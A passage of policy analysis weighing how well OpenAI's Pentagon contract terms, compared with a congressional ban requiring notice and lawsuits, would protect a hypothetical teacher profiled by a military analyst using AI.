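Suppose OpenAI gets every contract change it wants. The agreement forbids profiling Americans without individual suspicion, and the platform logs all 4,000 of the analyst's requests. A few weeks later, an auditor finds some of the requests and tells OpenAI's cleared lawyer. The arbitrators read the file and tell the command to delete the profiles. If the Pentagon refuses, OpenAI may have to return to the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money.

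The analyst could also have switched to another company's model on the same platform, or to ordinary mapping software, and OpenAI's contract would cover neither. The Pentagon could also end the agreement for convenience and choose a vendor that asks for fewer conditions. Even if these measures all worked, nobody would tell the teacher.

If Congress passed Slotkin's ban, required notice to everyone profiled, let them sue, and ordered judges to read the secret evidence despite the privilege, the law would cover every vendor's model. It would also cover models the government built itself, which a contract clause can't do because it needs a vendor. That difference matters because Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own AI capacity. The teacher would receive a letter and could sue, and a judge would read her page together with whatever the command knew about a threat to the base.

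That would give her a real chance, but only if the command sent the letter. Its lawyer might advise that being near the base was enough of a legal basis for each person, or that a page of purchased facts is not a profile. A command that thinks the law does not apply has no reason to notify anyone. Or the command might accept that the law applies but ask a judge each year to delay the notice because of the threat. Even if the letter arrived, the government could argue that Congress had no power to override the privilege, and the teacher might wait years for a ruling on that before any judge read her page.
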